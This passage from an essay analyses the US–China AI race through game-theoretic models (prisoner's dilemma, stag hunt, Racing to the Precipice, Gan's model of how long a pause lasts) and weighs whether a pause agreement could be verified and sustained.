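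Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never explains what a lead is. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An advantage matters if it changes what one country can do to the other, for instance by allowing cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from. It also has to last longer than the few weeks until a rival's next release. A country also needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones, however good its models are.

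These points count strongly against treating every lead as decisive. They are weaker for a future system that could do research by itself, because a small lead in such systems might grow quickly. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other advantage, we have no reason to assume that the United States will still control it. He accuses Amodei of a contradiction here, which is a little unfair, since Amodei considers both Chinese systems that escape control and ones that don't. But more powerful AI would make an accident worse if nobody could control it, as well as making a lead more decisive, so anyone who justifies racing by how powerful AI will be has to accept that the danger is greater too.

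The prospect of a decisive lead would also give the other side a reason to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. A comparison between racing and losing the lead should count that danger as a risk of racing. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more generally that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

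The evidence about whether China would carry on is mixed. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports a hostile official response to Amodei's September essay. But the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, so we can infer little from the response about how China would treat an offer to slow down together. The same month, fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

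Whether China would accept an AI deal probably depends on the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. He also thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal.

### A two-player game

A simple game shows when an agreement could work. Suppose our country and a rival must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to restrain its AI companies. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. But if either races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe, in which case each gets −100 instead. The table gives our expected payoff.

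| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 5 | −100*q* |
| We race | 10 − 110*q* | 5 − 105*q* |

If the rival shows restraint, racing is better for us when 10 − 110*q* is more than 5, which means *q* is below 5/110, or about 4.5 percent. If the rival races, racing is always better for us, because the danger is there anyway and racing lets us compete for the gains.

Below 4.5 percent the game is therefore a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Above 4.5 percent it is a *stag hunt*, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they think the other won't turn up. Each side now does best by matching what the other does, so either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last.

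*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. But the formula leaves out any loss from a shared catastrophe, which is like setting *q* to zero.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, adds the loss from catastrophe back into the calculation and finds the same switch to a stag hunt. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes when the probability of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. This is the textbook break-even formula, with the gain from winning in place of the loss from a false alarm.

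Some executives' stated preferences fit the stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. He answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In a stag hunt we should restrain if we are confident enough that the rival will. The confidence we need is (1 − *q*)/(21*q*).

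| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to restrain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% |

Someone who accepts the 2023 survey's median of 5 percent would have to be almost certain that the rival would also slow down, while someone who agrees with Irving's 50 percent could slow down even if they hardly trusted the rival. Verification can provide the missing confidence, though supporters of racing often doubt this. According to the same LessWrong post, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

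Suppose losing the race were worth −50 instead of 0, and the two racers were equally likely to win. If its rival holds back, a racer is still better off holding back too once the risk of catastrophe passes 4.5 percent, because that threshold depends only on how racing alone compares with mutual restraint. But at a 10 percent risk, a racer must now be 82 percent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 43 percent. The prospect of a terrible defeat therefore makes verification more important, but it doesn't rule out an agreement.

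Who bears the loss from a catastrophe matters more. Companies that each counted only 10 of the loss of 100 would race, whatever their rivals did, until *q* reached 25 percent. *The Suicide Region* (2025) uses a more elaborate model and finds that the race stops only if the racers bear the loss from ruin. It also calculates how much liability that would take.

The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If one racer brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a second raises it above about 14.3 percent, we do better to show restraint even if the rival races, and the claim that we must race because they will is wrong. The LessWrong post acknowledges that something similar could happen if a losing country's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

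*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but its model has two players who each choose only once. Real countries can change their minds. The paper acknowledges that in a longer game, a country might pause only until getting ahead became more beneficial than further safety work.

### Whether more information makes a race safer

Racers choose whether to race or stop, and they also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the second choice.

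1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting safety improves a team's chances.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team minds another team winning. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas, when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

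| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take risks that it would not otherwise have. Enmity between teams also adds to the danger, and halving it would cut the risk for five teams without such information from 60 to 20 percent.

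Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they shift towards speed as more companies share the same total. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and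 hope to win. The same reasoning makes racing the best reply to racing in the two-player game.

In their model, giving each company more resources can make the race safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of those resources on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make such a race less safe, though they would still slow AI down. In the model, a company that could credibly commit to going slower would also lead its competitors to slow down, and all of them could end up better off. A country's restraint might likewise influence its rival, but the two-player game excludes this possibility because both countries choose at once.

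Fudenberg and Koh study when a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop too. In their model, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good, and as long as either advances, it risks a disaster that ruins both. Suppose first that each firm can see at once when the other stops. Past a certain point, a firm would want to stop if its rival already had, because the extra profit no longer justifies the danger. Once the race reaches that point, either firm can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

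If news of a stop arrives slowly, a firm that stops may fall behind and still be destroyed in a disaster its rival causes, so both firms may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing leads to disaster after one year on average, if we take their unit of time to be a year. Racing forever can then be each firm's best reply only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. In their example, stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance that the rival will respond in time makes it worth stopping first.

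The result is less encouraging if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make rational firms less willing to stop, unless the news is fast enough. In the same example, suppose each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will respond quickly.

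These results don't contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues, because they concern different information. A racer may take more risks after learning how strong a rival is, but can safely stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Inspectors checking a treaty should therefore try to find out whether a country is still training stronger models while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are. That may be hard, since an inspector needs to look closely at a data centre to know what it is being used for.

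### How long an agreement could last

A government considering a pause also needs to know how long its rival would take to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another paper by Gan, estimates this for a follower six months behind the leader. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes.

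The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe in the model if companies continue their safety research during the pause.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% or 79% |

In the first year of a pause, the leader gets almost all the benefit without an agreement. If it keeps pausing after that, the follower will overtake it, so a longer pause requires both countries to stop.

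The two figures for a 24-month pause come from different assumptions about what happens after the first country reaches AI that surpasses top experts at everything. The lower figure, 7 percent, assumes that this ends the danger from both countries, perhaps because the first country uses its AI to stop the second's. The higher figure assumes that the second country continues until it reaches the same level, relying on its own weaker safety research. The lower figure therefore depends on the first country having a great deal of power over the second, which the second might not accept when signing the agreement.

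All these figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the six-month gap and the 12 months needed to close it are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months and that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

The continued growth of computing power gives the paper its title. During a pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. A follower that cheated would therefore catch up faster the later it started. It would take 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader would have less and less time to notice and respond, so inspectors would have to look harder, which costs more.

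Gan then asks when both countries would choose to comply, assigning each outcome an illustrative value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without a response 3.2, racing together 1, and waiting while the other races 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because control of AI is so valuable that a country gains by cheating if it isn't caught. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, since a country that is caught gets 1 instead of 3.2. That is a low standard for safety, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

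The agreement can last until month 18.9, when the inspections needed to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign if it cost twice as much. If they also agreed to do equally good safety research, it could last until month 25.5. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, which is too quick for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Countries that are nearly equal therefore need cheaper monitoring to make a deal.

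Greater danger doesn't always make restraint easier to sustain either. The game uses milder risks than the rest of the scenario, which puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent. At that level, a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather let it win than resume racing. The follower would know this, so the threat of a race wouldn't deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to be believable, and an agreement could hold from then until month 10.4. In the two-player game, a higher chance of catastrophe always made restraint easier to sustain, but those players didn't need to threaten each other with a race.

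Gan's results show that it is too simple to say nobody can verify an agreement. Verification can be imperfect, but it must be fast and cheap enough for the time available, and that time shrinks.

### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow AI down, but disagree about how much a country can achieve alone. Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

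Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, reads this as implying that slowing down at home is probably enough, although Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland thinks many years of slowing down are necessary. That is far longer than the US lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

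Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. But even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to use for alignment research may be longer than the United States can pause alone without losing its lead. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up. Halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower, for example through better security, would extend this to about 15 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, would extend it to only about 13. These measures would add some margin to a one-year pause, but not enough for a two-year pause.

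Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, arguing that the real US advantage is about nine times China's computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. A leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match China's progress with a fraction of its own computing power and use the rest for safety. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow progress much, since accidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. But the US could suddenly lose its lead if China stole the models, so the case depends on using the time to improve security.

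Gan's model partly supports this. If the leader put 5 percent of its computing power into improving AI and 25 percent into safety, it would keep its lead and cut the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 41 percent. But some ways of slowing down could make things worse. Requiring companies to do AI research with models several months old would lower the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent, while raising the global chance to 87 percent. A limit on monthly risk would raise the global chance to 97 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

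Amodei's waiting period works in a similar way, so this is a reason to worry about one country adopting it alone, though his suggested 60 to 90 days may be too short to do as much harm. The model's numbers can't settle his dispute with Lifland, because the most important ones came from Lifland's own organisation.

Amodei's plans for China are also in tension. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The controls give the United States more time to slow down alone and more time to detect cheating. But if Salib is right that China will reject permanent second place, controls with no prospect of ending could prevent the agreement the United States would need for a longer pause.
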